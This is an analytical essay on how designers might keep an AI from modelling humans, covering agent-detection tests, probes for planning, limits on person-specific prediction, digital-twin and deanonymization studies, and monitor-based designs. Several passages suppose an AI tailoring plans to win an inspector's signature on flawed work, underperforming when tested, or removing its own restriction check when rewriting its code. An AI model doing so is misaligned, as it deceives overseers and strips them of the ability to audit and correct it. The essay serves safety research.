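They tested the method on a triangle that moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the probability that it was an agent fell to about four in a billion. When it went straight to a balloon, the probability that it was a device fell to about one in a thousand. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident. In another run, it headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. An agent with a fixed goal was a worse explanation of this path than a device, but an agent that could change its goal was a far better explanation than either.

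The answer therefore depends on which explanations the engineers think of. Suppose they add a device, a table listing the busiest direction at each crossing, that also predicts each of the passenger's moves with probability 0.85. If they compare the agent only with this device, the evidence favours neither, and the probability of an agent stays at 0.1. A mechanical rule can match the predictions made from a goal, just as a rule about behaviour can match those made from a belief in the logical problem in animal psychology. With unlimited computing power, the observer could describe any agent as a device by lengthening the program by a fixed amount, so Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising descriptions that take a long time to run.

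They discuss three of Dennett's examples. A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it's cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. For the third example, a game-playing computer, they use the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program. The network can choose strong moves without looking ahead, yet it is much easier to describe as wanting to win than as a huge list of weights. So the test detects behaviour that a goal explains well, while the ban is about internal structure. AlphaGo's network shows that a system can behave this way without searching for the best action.

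### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that a test of this kind considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe behaves ideally for stopping the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

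Their main example is a mouse on ice, choosing between two squares. It has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the square it chooses, and otherwise slips to the other one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If experimenters make the cheese more likely to be on the left, and the mouse can learn this, a mouse that is an agent will start going left. It should also change sides if the ice instead becomes so slippery that it usually lands on the square it didn't choose.

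This test suits a world model well because the engineers can change the simulated city as often as they like. They could send the airport tram to the harbour instead and see whether the simulated traveller takes another line. But they would have to let him learn about the change. If they moved a stop without telling him and he walked to its old location, they might wrongly conclude that their model contained no agent.

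A thermostat fails the test because it would go on switching the heater on when the room is cold, even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards. Once its behaviour is fixed, such a system usually isn't an agent by itself, but the system together with its training is.

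They regard this as an insight about where simple systems get their goals, but it makes a ban hard to apply. If engineers look only at the finished model, the ban may miss a frozen component that plays a passenger. If they also consider the process that produced the model, the ban might cover even the curve showing that passengers arrive shortly before departure. That curve has its shape because real people dislike waiting. If the trams began to leave at random times, people would change their habits, and the next curve fitted to the ticket records would be flatter.

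Programs that predict or plan routes are a harder case than thermostats. Transport planners often predict which route people will take with a "logit" formula, which makes each route's share proportional to e raised to a negative multiple of its travel time. If that multiple is 0.2 per minute, and the tram takes 20 minutes and the bus 25, then 73% of travellers take the tram. If roadworks slow the tram to 30 minutes, its share drops to 27%. The formula responds to a change in consequences as an agent should, so it seems to pass Kenton and colleagues' test, although it is only two exponentials and a division. An ordinary navigation program passes too, because it finds another way when a street is closed. A ban based on this test would take away some of a tram planner's most useful tools, although it is very hard to believe that any of these tools can suffer.

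### Measuring goal-directedness

Perhaps the ban should apply only above a certain degree of agency. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give systems a score instead of sorting them into agents and others. The score is the amount by which a hypothesis about a system's goal predicts its choices better than chance. For a single decision between k options, it is

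average of ln(probability the goal hypothesis gives to the actual choice) − ln(1/k)

An agent can have a goal and still pursue it badly, so the hypothesis must allow for incompetence. It assumes that the system chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × the option's expected value), where β measures how reliably the system picks the better option. The score uses the β that best predicts the system's choices.

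In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The best-fitting hypothesis has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. The logit formula has the same form as their model of an imperfect agent, and with trams at 20 minutes and buses at 25 it scores about 0.11.

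The score has some sensible properties. A system scores zero for any goal it can't affect, and doubling all the values doesn't change the score. The score also depends on how hard the goal is. In a small simulated world, an agent that behaved perfectly scored lower for its official goal as the researchers enlarged the target area, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying.

But the score doesn't rise with anything that would make a simulated passenger matter morally. It adds up over decisions. A thermostat that decides every minute whether to heat makes 1,440 decisions a day, so it could score as much as 1,440 × 0.69, or about 1,000. A simulated passenger who decides once between two stops can't score more than 0.69, however rich his inner life, so any threshold low enough to catch him would also catch the thermostat.

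MacDermott and colleagues also warn that the result depends heavily on which variables the engineers examine. With a flexible enough set of possible goals, any system that behaves predictably gets the highest possible score for producing its own outputs. A system may also be strongly pursuing a goal that nobody thought to measure, and then its score will be misleadingly low. They therefore treat the score as evidence and say that a lack of evidence doesn't show a lack of goals. But a one-sided test needs a guarantee that a low score means the model is safe.

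### Reading beliefs into a machine

Another approach is to check whether a system's internal states can stand for beliefs. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) let an observer assign to each state of a machine a belief, expressed as probabilities for some hidden fact. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine into a new state, the belief assigned to that state is the one Bayes' rule requires.

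Very simple machines can satisfy this. One of their examples stores only the difference between how often it has received two kinds of input. A counter above a tram door could work this way, adding one when somebody gets on and subtracting one when somebody gets off. An observer can read it as wondering whether three quarters of the people using the door are getting on, or only one quarter. Each person who gets on makes the first possibility three times as likely relative to the second, and each person who gets off makes it a third as likely. If the counter started at zero with even odds and shows 3, it "believes" the first possibility with odds of 27 to 1. Another observer could use 60% and 40% as the two possibilities and read the same 3 as odds of about 3.4 to 1. Both readings are consistent, and the counter's workings don't determine which is right.

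Every machine also has a trivial reading, in which its beliefs have no content that could change. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a related result. An observer can always interpret anything that can keep a situation within acceptable limits as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. Even a doorstop can be interpreted this way, with the single belief that things are within the limits. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs that change in complicated ways as the clues come in. The researchers expect many interesting systems to lie in between. Excluding trivial readings would exempt the doorstop, but the door counter would still be classed as having beliefs.

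On their account, the observer decides where the system ends, what it is trying to do and how it does it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from internal states. Designers could accept this if they only wanted a convention like a speed limit, which works because speed is closely related to harm. But whether a simulated passenger suffers presumably doesn't depend on how an observer describes him.

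### Looking for planners inside trained networks

Engineers can also inspect the model's internals for planning mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues thought this might have advantages over watching behaviour, but considered the methods immature. Later work has found plans inside trained networks, including networks whose designers never built in a planner.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The researchers decoded the network's plans using probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activity. Some of the plans were complete solutions to the level. Others had the right overall shape but a few wrong steps, perhaps because the network was still evaluating variations. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025)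 describes a Sokoban network that failed on a 40-by-40 level, where its plan faded after 10 to 15 squares. When the researchers adjusted the weights so that the plan could spread further, the network solved the level.

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) contains a useful checklist for what counts as planning, written for grading AI agents that investigate networks of this kind. The plan should improve over successive steps of internal computation, and the network should revise it when a route is blocked or worse than another. The network should also build plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and extend several partial plans at once. The logit formula does none of this, so a ban on planning machinery could exempt it, which the behavioural tests can't do. But many navigation programs do search forwards from the start and backwards from the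 destination, and the ban would stop the tram planner from using one of these to predict where people will walk.

Finding a plan in a network doesn't show that the network uses it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tests for the two separately in language models. A probe can show that information about later text is present at some point in the model. To test whether the information there affects the output, researchers replace the activity at that point with activity from another run and see whether the output changes, a method called activation patching. Where the information had an effect depended on the model's size and architecture, and strong probe results didn't guarantee that it had an effect anywhere. An engineer who relied on probes alone might therefore report a plan that doesn't affect the model's output.

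Results for language models that act in an environment are also mixed. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a model moved through a grid towards a target. Probes recovered a coarse map with the approximate positions of the model and its target, and the model's moves mostly agreed with this map. When the model reasoned before moving, its internal activity contained less information about the layout and more about the next move. An engineer could therefore get a different impression of the same agent depending on when they probed it.

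These studies look for the network's own plans and goals. The ban covers planners that a network runs to predict someone else, and the two may be hard to tell apart. If a language model writes a story about a swindler, a probe might find a plan to cheat someone, and engineers would need to know whether the plan belongs to the character or to the model. A failed search is also poor evidence that a model is safe, because a probe finds only the kind of information researchers trained it to find. These methods can justify removing a component in which they find a planner, but they can't yet show that a model contains none.

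### Reasoning about agents in general

An AI can study agents without simulating one. It could prove theorems in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its goals and information, without considering any particular human. Designers might want an AI to study agents, since much AI safety work is about how agents behave. They may also be unable to prevent it, because a system that decides how to use its own computing time is already reasoning about something rather like an agent.

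General knowledge about agents is dangerous because it also applies to the people in charge. An AI that had never heard of humans could infer that someone runs its computer. If that someone is an agent, the AI could start to work out what would influence them.

In a comment on *Nonperson Predicates*, a reader distinguishes forbidding a hypothesis from forbidding certain ways of considering it, so that an AI might reason abstractly about what a forbidden model would do without running it. A ban on agent-like structure would allow a theorem about agents, which is abstract in this sense and selects no actions.

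The case changes a little when the AI applies the theorem to a person. Suppose it learns from the inspector's job description that she faces a penalty of 3 for refusing a plan, in trouble with her superiors, and a penalty of 10 for signing a bad one if anyone finds out. Decision theory then predicts that she will sign a bad plan if the chance of discovery is below 0.3. An AI trying to get her signature on one can use this to work out how well it has to hide the flaws. This comparison of penalties is arguably a tiny agent by Kenton and colleagues' test, because its prediction changes when the consequences do, but it isn't a planner by the standard of the Sokoban checklist.

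Designers who only want to avoid mind crime can allow both the theorem and the comparison, since neither contains anyone who could suffer. If they also want to prevent manipulation or keep the AI from thinking about distant superintelligences, they have to restrict general reasoning about agents, even where it involves no agent-like structure. An AI can reason about what distant superintelligences would do even if it knows only that they are agents.

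## Forbidding accurate prediction of particular people

Testers can measure how well an AI predicts the inspector without deciding whether it attributes beliefs to her, simulates her or merely compares the penalties she faces. They describe plans that she has already judged, ask the AI for her verdicts, and count how many it gets right. They then subtract the number an AI would get right with only general facts about inspectors and tram plans. The difference is person-specific accuracy, which this ban would keep small.

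A limit on accuracy treats equally dangerous systems equally. An AI that represents the passenger's mistaken belief and an AI that only counts what other regulars did can both give a 0.72 chance that he will still be at the old stop in five minutes. A ban on belief attribution would forbid only the first. The limit also covers the case of the long safety annex. An AI that has learned from the inspector's file that long annexes get her signature will predict her better than one that knows only about inspectors in general. A test would show this even if nothing in the AI represents her boredom.

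### The independent audit

Kumar and Garrabrant give the best reason for such a limit in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They argue that a plan's appeal is weaker evidence of its quality if the AI that wrote it knew what people approve of. They distinguish what people want, on reflection, from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approving a plan after an hour's reading. An AI that models human judgement models these procedures. If a bad plan that looks good is easier to write than a good plan, an AI that aims for approval will tend to write the bad one.

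An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Half of the AI's plans are good, and the inspector signs 70% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. If the AI knows nothing about her, her signature raises the probability that a plan is good from 0.5 to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15), or 0.7. Now suppose the AI uses her past decisions to predict her verdict, and is right 90% of the time for good and bad plans alike. It rewrites each plan, changing the order, the wording and the length of the annexes, until it has a draft that it expects her to sign. It expects her to sign about one in four drafts of a bad plan, so the search is short. She then signs 90% of whatever the AI submits. The probability that a signed plan is good is now 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.45), or 0.5, the same as before she read it, so the city learns nothing from her signature even though she is as careful as ever.

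Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about ordinary programming mistakes. An error could reverse the sign of an AI's objective, so that it pursues the opposite of what its makers intended. In that case, they would rather the objective concerned abstract puzzles than human preferences, because an AI that knows in detail what people want and works against it could do far more harm than one that wastes electricity working against a puzzle's solution.

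### Measuring a prediction in bits

Counting correct answers is a crude measure, because 90% is impressive for a verdict that could go either way and poor for one that is nearly always yes. Mutual information corrects for this. It starts from entropy, the uncertainty in a quantity, which for a verdict V is

H(V) = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the possible verdicts and p is the probability of each. The inspector's verdicts split evenly, so H(V) is 1 bit. The mutual information between her verdict and the plan's quality Q is the amount by which knowing the quality reduces that uncertainty:

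I(V; Q) = H(V) − H(V | Q)

Quality alone predicts her 70% of the time. If the errors are symmetric, the remaining uncertainty is −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3, or 0.88 bits, so quality carries 0.12 bits. Adding her record R raises the accuracy to 90% and the information to 0.53 bits. What the record adds to the quality is the conditional mutual information:

I(V; R | Q) = H(V | Q) − H(V | Q, R) = 0.88 − 0.47 = 0.41 bits

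The conditional form matters because any competent planner has some information about the verdict. In a 2021 public conversation between Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, Donald Hobson objected that plain mutual information is too low a bar and wanted something closer to mutual information conditional on physics and other background facts. Garrabrant replied that he hadn't meant mutual information as the official measure, only that checking for human models would have something in common with checking for mutual information. He thought the right concept might be a "logical mutual information", which nobody has defined.

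Presumably he wanted a measure that takes account of reasoning. The standard formula doesn't account for how hard it is to extract information. If the AI holds an encrypted copy of the inspector's file and would need a million years to decrypt it, the file may still score as highly informative. Conditioning on background facts can cause the opposite error. If those facts include the physical state of the inspector's brain, they may already determine her verdict. Her record would then add zero bits, even for an AI that uses it to predict her very well.

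Testing actual predictions avoids some of this, because it records what the AI managed to work out. But the testers still have to choose the background. In the calculation above it was only the plan's quality. Inspectors in general may also be inclined to sign plans that have long annexes or that show wheelchair ramps on the first page. If an AI that knows such things can predict this inspector 80% of the time, the figures look like this:

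| What the AI knows | Verdicts it predicts correctly | Information about the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The plan's quality | 70% | 0.12 bits |
| Quality and the habits of inspectors in general | 80% | 0.28 bits |
| Quality, general habits and this inspector's record | 90% | 0.53 bits |

With general habits in the background, the person-specific part falls from 0.41 bits to 0.25, although neither the AI nor the inspector has changed.

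### How well current systems predict individuals

Researchers have been trying to build what this ban would forbid. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines a "digital twin" as a model that starts from one person's real responses and answers new questions as that person would. Park, Zou and colleagues reported some of the best results in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers gave a language model each transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and told it to imitate the person. The model answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, and matched the person's own answer 69% of the time. Random guessing would have matched 27%.

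When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their earlier answers 81% of the time. Relative to that, the simulations were about 85% as accurate as the people themselves, but simulations given only age, gender, race and political ideology reached 71% on the same scale. A revised abstract of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* reports a smaller gap, with 83% for interviews, 86% for interviews and surveys together, and 74% for demographic facts alone. So most of the accuracy comes from knowing what sort of person is answering. The interviews made no significant difference to the size of the errors in five economic games with real money at stake, which are perhaps closer to an inspector's decision than an opinion survey is.

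Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found much less person-specific accuracy. They had each person's answers to more than 500 questions, and ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. They scored each prediction by how close it came on the answer scale, so predicting 6 when someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. Digital twins given the full record averaged 0.748 and those given only demographic facts averaged 0.746, a difference that could easily be chance. Random answers averaged 0.629.

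The full record did improve the correlation across people, which measures whether twins give higher answers for people who really do answer higher. Peng and colleagues calculated this for each outcome, and it was 0.20 with the full record and 0.15 with demographic facts. That is still weak, but for one outcome, how far people felt a lack of control, the full record raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 while accuracy hardly changed. To explain how this can happen, they give the example of two people of similar background who rate themselves 2 and 4. A demographic twin predicts 3 for both. A full twin might predict 3 and 5, which is just as far off on average but puts the two in the right order.

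This is a problem for the ban, because someone who wants to exploit people often only needs to rank them. A fraudster choosing which of two inspectors to approach needs to know which is more trusting, not exactly how trusting each one is. A test based on average error could therefore pass a system that is quite good at picking the easier target.

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the inspector's case, because it predicts Dutch panel members' later answers from their earlier ones. The researchers sampled 500 panel members for each of two prediction tasks and gave language models different amounts of information about them. The table shows their results for GPT-5.4 on one of these tasks alongside the other results. The scales differ, so only results in the same row can be compared.

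| Study and measure | Nothing personal | Background facts | Fullest record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, revised: accuracy relative to people's own consistency | not given | 74% | 86% |
| Peng and colleagues: closeness on the answer scale | 0.734 | 0.746 | 0.748 |
| Jia and colleagues: exact matches | 47.8% | 50.7% | 53.1% |

The person-specific part of the Dutch result is 2.4 percentage points if background facts such as age and income count as general, and 5.3 if they count as personal. Jia and colleagues also found that the models did worst on people with rare patterns of answers, so being unusual may protect a passenger from accurate prediction more than any rule would.

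A model can be accurate on average without predicting individuals at all. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four language models people's Facebook posts and asked the models to fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as those people. The models' answers weren't consistently more accurate with the posts than without them, and more text didn't reliably help. The answers were often near the middle of the scale, which is about right for most people but badly wrong for those who are unusually anxious or outgoing.

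These results make current language models look fairly harmless by the standard of the ban, but there are two reasons not to rely on them. Newer models have since overtaken those used in all four studies. Most of the studies also tested predictions only distantly related to the evidence, such as predicting a job application from a personality test. By contrast, the inspector's file contains her verdicts on earlier tram plans, and the AI would be predicting her verdict on another one. Somebody with a few hundred such verdicts might do quite well with ordinary statistics.

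### Identifying people from what they write

Language models are much better at inferring facts about people from their writing. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected comments from 520 Reddit users and tested whether models could infer eight attributes, including location, age, income and place of birth. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time. In one example, someone complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and the model infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns. Human readers supplied the correct answers by studying the profiles, so the test measured agreement with careful readers rather than with the users themselves. The models cost about a hundredth as much as the human readers.

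After a commercial tool removed every place name it could detect, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

Inferring attributes is a step towards identifying someone. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues gave an AI agent with web access the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, with names and links removed. It correctly identified 226 (67%), and about nine in ten of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. These people were easier to find than most because they had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, which is how the researchers knew the answers. In a harder test, the agent tried to identify the scientists in 33 of 125 partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published. It identified nine, as far as the researchers could verify, named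 the wrong person twice, and gave no name for the other 22.

Lermen and colleagues also tested how the number of candidates affects the result. Their system started from a LinkedIn profile and looked for the same person's Hacker News account. With 1,000 candidates, it found 68% of the accounts while keeping nine in ten of its guesses correct. With 89,000, it still found 55%. Picking one person out of 89,000 takes about 16.4 bits (log₂ 89,000), forty times the 0.41 bits that the inspector's record adds about her verdict.

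Identifying a person is therefore different from predicting what they will decide. An AI could be certain who the inspector is and have no idea whether she will sign. But removing her name from the file is an unreliable safeguard, because the AI may recognise her from her comments on earlier plans and then look up everything else she has published.

### Learning about someone during a conversation

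An AI may not need records about a person to predict what she cares about, because general knowledge and a minute of conversation can be enough. Suppose it knows only that half of all inspectors care mainly about cost and half mainly about safety, and that those who care about safety ask about it in 80% of their questions, while the others do so in 40%. An inspector it has no records on then asks three questions in a row about safety. Each question doubles the odds that safety is her main concern, so the odds rise from even to 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89.

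Deleting stored facts about her from a database, or making a trained model unlearn a named person, wouldn't prevent this. Staab and colleagues point out that a model can leak memorised data only if it was in the training data, but can draw inferences from any text it receives. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy and language models, found that only 5.8% of published work was about this kind of indirect inference.

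A model can also infer a user's characteristics without anyone asking it to. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) describes probes that researchers trained to read these characteristics from a model's internal activity. The probes were right about 80% of the time on real conversations, and their accuracy rose as the conversations went on. A chatbot can learn such details faster by steering the conversation. Staab and colleagues had one version of GPT-4 chat with another, which played a person and had instructions not to reveal that person's home, age or sex. The first version guessed these correctly 59% of the time. The researchers thought it unethical to try this on real people, and nobody has shown the same rate with them.

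The inspector can't easily protect herself by being careful. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 Americans to judge what a model could infer from short texts, and the participants did only slightly better than chance. The AI may also learn about the people who train it. Shah and Garrabrant agreed in their conversation that people reveal more about themselves when they comment on how an AI reached its answer than when they only score the result.

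A limit on accuracy would have to cover what the AI works out while it is running, as well as what it has stored. One way to limit accuracy is to wipe the AI's memory after each meeting, which stops it from building up a picture of a particular person over months but not during an hour-long meeting. Another is to keep it from talking to that person. Making it ignore what it can infer from the person's questions would be harder, since it has to understand the questions to answer them.

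Testing is also harder than it first appeared, because an AI can act on a prediction without stating it, and may do badly on purpose when testers ask for one. Nguyen cites studies in which language models misled evaluators about their own abilities. Testers could instead give the AI the same city and the same passengers, but a different inspector's file each time, and check whether its plans change. If the annex grows by thirty pages whenever this inspector's file is attached, the AI is using what it knows about her, whatever it predicts when asked.

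### Crowds

The ban does not cover predictions about groups, which can undermine an audit just as badly. Suppose the AI knows only the habits of inspectors in general, and this lets it predict this inspector's decisions correctly 80% of the time. It can redraft each plan until it expects her to sign, and she will sign 80% of what it submits. If its predictions are equally reliable for good and bad plans, a signed plan is again no more likely to be good than an unsigned one, even though the AI has no person-specific accuracy. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument was about models of human judgement, and it does not require the judgement to belong to a particular human.

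The same is true of large-scale persuasion. If half a million residents vote on the tram network and a different wording of the leaflet wins over an extra 2% of them, that is 10,000 votes, and the AI needn't know which residents cast them.

It is less clear how well language models can predict such effects. Park and colleagues ran five social science experiments on both their participants and the simulations. Effect sizes in the simulations correlated with those in people at 0.98 when the simulations used interviews, and at 0.93 when they used only demographic facts. One experiment largely determines both figures, because its effect was 9.45 standard deviations in people and none of the others reached 1. Without it the correlations are about 0.75 and 0.55, from only four experiments, so the similarity of the first two figures is weak evidence that personal information adds almost nothing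 to predictions about crowds. The simulations also exaggerated effects, and one of 0.33 in people came out as 5.52 with demographic facts. Peng and colleagues found that their twins' average answer to a question was about as far from the truth as the average from a sample of ten people.

Someone who wants to persuade a city can send each of two leaflets to a thousand households and see which works, which is a better method than predicting how particular people will respond. An AI that can run such trials can learn what persuades a crowd even if limits are placed on how it predicts individuals.

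### Choosing a limit

The ban also needs a limit on how much information a person's record can add to a prediction, and it is hard to find one that separates the harmful cases from the harmless. Suppose a passenger takes the 8:05 tram on 95% of weekdays. General facts about commuters give a 50% chance that someone like him will be on it, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. His ticket record reduces that to 0.29 bits, so it supplies 0.71 bits about each morning, while the inspector's record supplies only 0.41 bits about her verdict. A limit of half a bit would therefore prevent the AI from harmlessly expecting the passenger at his usual stop, but would still allow it to choose the draft that the inspector will sign.

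Lowering the limit far enough to protect the inspector would remove most of the usefulness of ticket records. Testers could set different limits for different decisions, strict for verdicts on the AI's own work and loose for tram journeys. This is sensible, and laws on profiling face a similar choice, but somebody would have to list the decisions that matter, because they can't be worked out from the accuracy figure.

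Kumar and Garrabrant argue that if modelling humans is a good idea, it is important to do it very well, and otherwise it is best not to do it at all. An AI with a mediocre model of people might misunderstand what the operator wants and still know enough to mislead the inspector. Their argument favours deciding early in a project whether the system will have human models, rather than capping accuracy, which would leave it with poor ones.

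For a single decision, the operator can get the effect of a very strict limit without measuring anything, by having the AI submit its final plan and only then drawing an inspector at random from a large pool. The AI may have a detailed model of everyone in the pool, but it can't tailor the plan to the one who will be drawn, though it can still tailor it to the average inspector.

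## Listing permitted models instead of defining a mind

If a ban depends on a definition, the AI may use whatever the definition misses. For example, a ban on belief variables still allows the AI to count how often regular passengers return to a tram stop's old location. Designers can instead list the kinds of models of people the AI may use and forbid all others, so they never have to define a mind. Security engineers similarly set firewalls to block every connection they haven't listed, without having to define an attack.

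The tram planner's list might contain a queue formula, a curve of passenger arrival times, and the logit formula for how travellers divide between routes. An engineer can check each one in an afternoon. The list excludes a simulated passenger who follows a fixed script but may still feel cold, whereas a ban on agent-like structure would allow one. If the designers forget a harmless model, the trams run a little worse, and they create a danger only if they list a dangerous model.

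Unfortunately, they could do that by accident, because a harmless formula can have a harmful use. The logit formula can predict choices other than routes, with any score in place of travel time. Suppose the options are signing a plan and refusing it. If signing scores 2.2 higher than refusing when the safety annex is long, and the two score the same when it is short, the formula predicts that the inspector will sign 90% of plans with long annexes and 50% of the others. Those are the figures in her file, so the AI has used only a permitted formula to learn how to get her signature. The designers therefore have to specify each model's purpose as well as its form, for example "route choice, in groups of at least a thousand passengers".

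Designers who list the permitted models also have to decide when the list applies. It restricts models of people, but the planner should be free to use any model of steel, electricity or weather. The system therefore needs a way to tell the two kinds of problem apart, and the behaviourist-genie proposal contains two designs for doing so.

### Sending problems about people to permitted models

One design is for an AI that may rewrite its own code. When it needs to predict something, it checks whether the problem might become a problem about minds. If not, it can use any method. If so, it must use only the permitted models and accept their answer, even if it could easily build a better model.

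Suppose the AI planner is investigating why trams lose two minutes at one stop. It may freely model the gradient, the signals and a slow door motor. It then considers whether passengers crowd around the front door because the shelter is there. The problem is now partly about people, and the planner has to notice this before it starts working out why they prefer the shelter. From then on, it may use only a permitted model, such as a formula for boarding times.

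Things that humans have only partly affected are the hardest to classify, and under Arbital's proposal the AI should recognise these too. For example, rails wear faster where full trams brake, so rail wear depends on when people travel. If the AI treats rail wear as a problem about people, it has to predict the wear with queue formulas, which contain nothing about steel. But if it ignores indirect human influence, it can study which documents the transport department returns with a stamp, which is formally a problem about paper even though the answer describes the inspector's habits.

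Even a very good detector would miss some cases. If the planner takes on a million modelling problems a day, a tenth of them involve people, and the detector catches 99.9% of those, it misses 100 a day. An AI that keeps whatever improves its predictions will tend to keep the resulting models.

Arbital also considers an exception that would let the AI have a more sophisticated model of some of the programmers' intentions, as long as the model isn't good enough for the AI to manipulate them. The planner could use this model to work out what they mean by "a reasonable walk to the stop". But learning that they badly want approval by March would help it both understand its instructions and predict when they are likely to overlook a flaw. To write this exception, the designers would have to separate harmless knowledge of a person from dangerous knowledge, which they had hoped to avoid by using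 a list.

Finally, the restriction has to stay in place when the AI rewrites its own code. The check takes time and often forces the AI to use a worse model, so an AI that judges new versions of its code by speed and accuracy will see removing the check as an improvement.

### Having people approve each subject

In the other design, the AI does not improve itself and people do the checking. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes an AI made of algorithms its builders understand. It might get its power from a very large cluster of computers. People continuously monitor its processes and the problems it is trying to solve. When it needs to work on a new subject, they identify the subject and decide whether to allow it.

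The monitors can do this without a theory of minds, by approving subjects such as "braking distances on wet rails" and never approving "distant superintelligences" or "ways to influence the programmers". Arbital suggests that this might solve most of the problem, provided that the AI never evades the list, even by accident. Drivers cause some delays, for example, so a model of delays could gradually come to include a model of each driver without the AI ever requesting a new subject.

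The monitors also have to keep up with the AI's requests. Arbital gives the example of an AI that tries to open a new area of human modelling every second, which comes to 86,400 requests a day. If each check takes ten minutes, 600 monitors have to be at work at all times, which requires about 2,500 full-time staff. If the monitors should refuse one request in a hundred but wrongly approve one in a hundred of those, they let through eight or nine harmful subjects a day. Approving a broader subject, such as "how people behave at tram stops", might replace thousands of checks, but it would also let the AI study how to make a crowd at a stop do what it wants.

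The design assumes that the builders know what kinds of model the AI can form. With modern neural networks, they know the training algorithm but not, in advance, what a network will learn. A network whose listed subject is delays may model almost anything that helps predict them, so the monitors would have to inspect the network as well as the list of subjects.

### Keeping people out of the subject matter

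Designers could instead give the AI only work that doesn't involve people. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger calls this "STEM AI" in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). The designers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which reveal what a model is computing, to make sure it isn't modelling anything else.

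Kumar and Garrabrant suggest in *Thoughts on Human Models* that an AI trained in a program-generated virtual environment is significantly less likely to develop human models than one trained on human-made text and video. Filtering a language model's training data is a weaker restriction of the same kind.

To use such a system for trams, engineers would have to turn the job into mathematics. They might supply a table of trips between districts and the cost of track per kilometre, and ask for the cheapest network that keeps total travel time below a limit. The table still contains a little information about people, such as when they go to work, but the AI doesn't need to work out why they travel then. Writing the problem down is the hard part. If the engineers ask for the least total time spent waiting at stops, the AI can close the quiet stops, because that removes the waiting time there.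 As Kumar and Garrabrant point out, explicit objectives usually leave out things that people care about, and it is hard to see how a machine could fill the gaps without modelling humans.

Hubinger finds another gap in the restriction. A model limited to permitted subjects might create other models without that limit. The tram system could, for example, write a scheduling program that learns from live ticket data and so begins to model passengers. Hubinger suggests preventing the AI from running any internal process that searches for ways to reach a goal, or ensuring that any such process has no goal beyond its immediate task. Either approach would bring back the problem of recognising agents inside a model, though he hopes it would be easier to solve in a system that doesn't model humans.

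Hubinger thinks that confining an AI to science could massively limit its uses, but that the benefits might still be huge. Curing major diseases or developing nanotechnology could be worth more than anything else advanced AI offers. The technology might even give its owners enough of a lead to invest heavily in making other kinds of AI safe. But STEM AI can't help with that work, because making an AI serve people requires thinking about people. Hubinger notes that every other proposal he reviews could help. He worries that STEM AI would make powerful AI easier to build without making it safer.

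Garrabrant has had trouble naming a use for such a system that would make the world safe from other AI. In his 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah, he suggested that it might invent brain-scanning technology, but when a listener asked for other examples, he said he couldn't give a good story in terms of today's physics.

### Can overseers tell physics from people?

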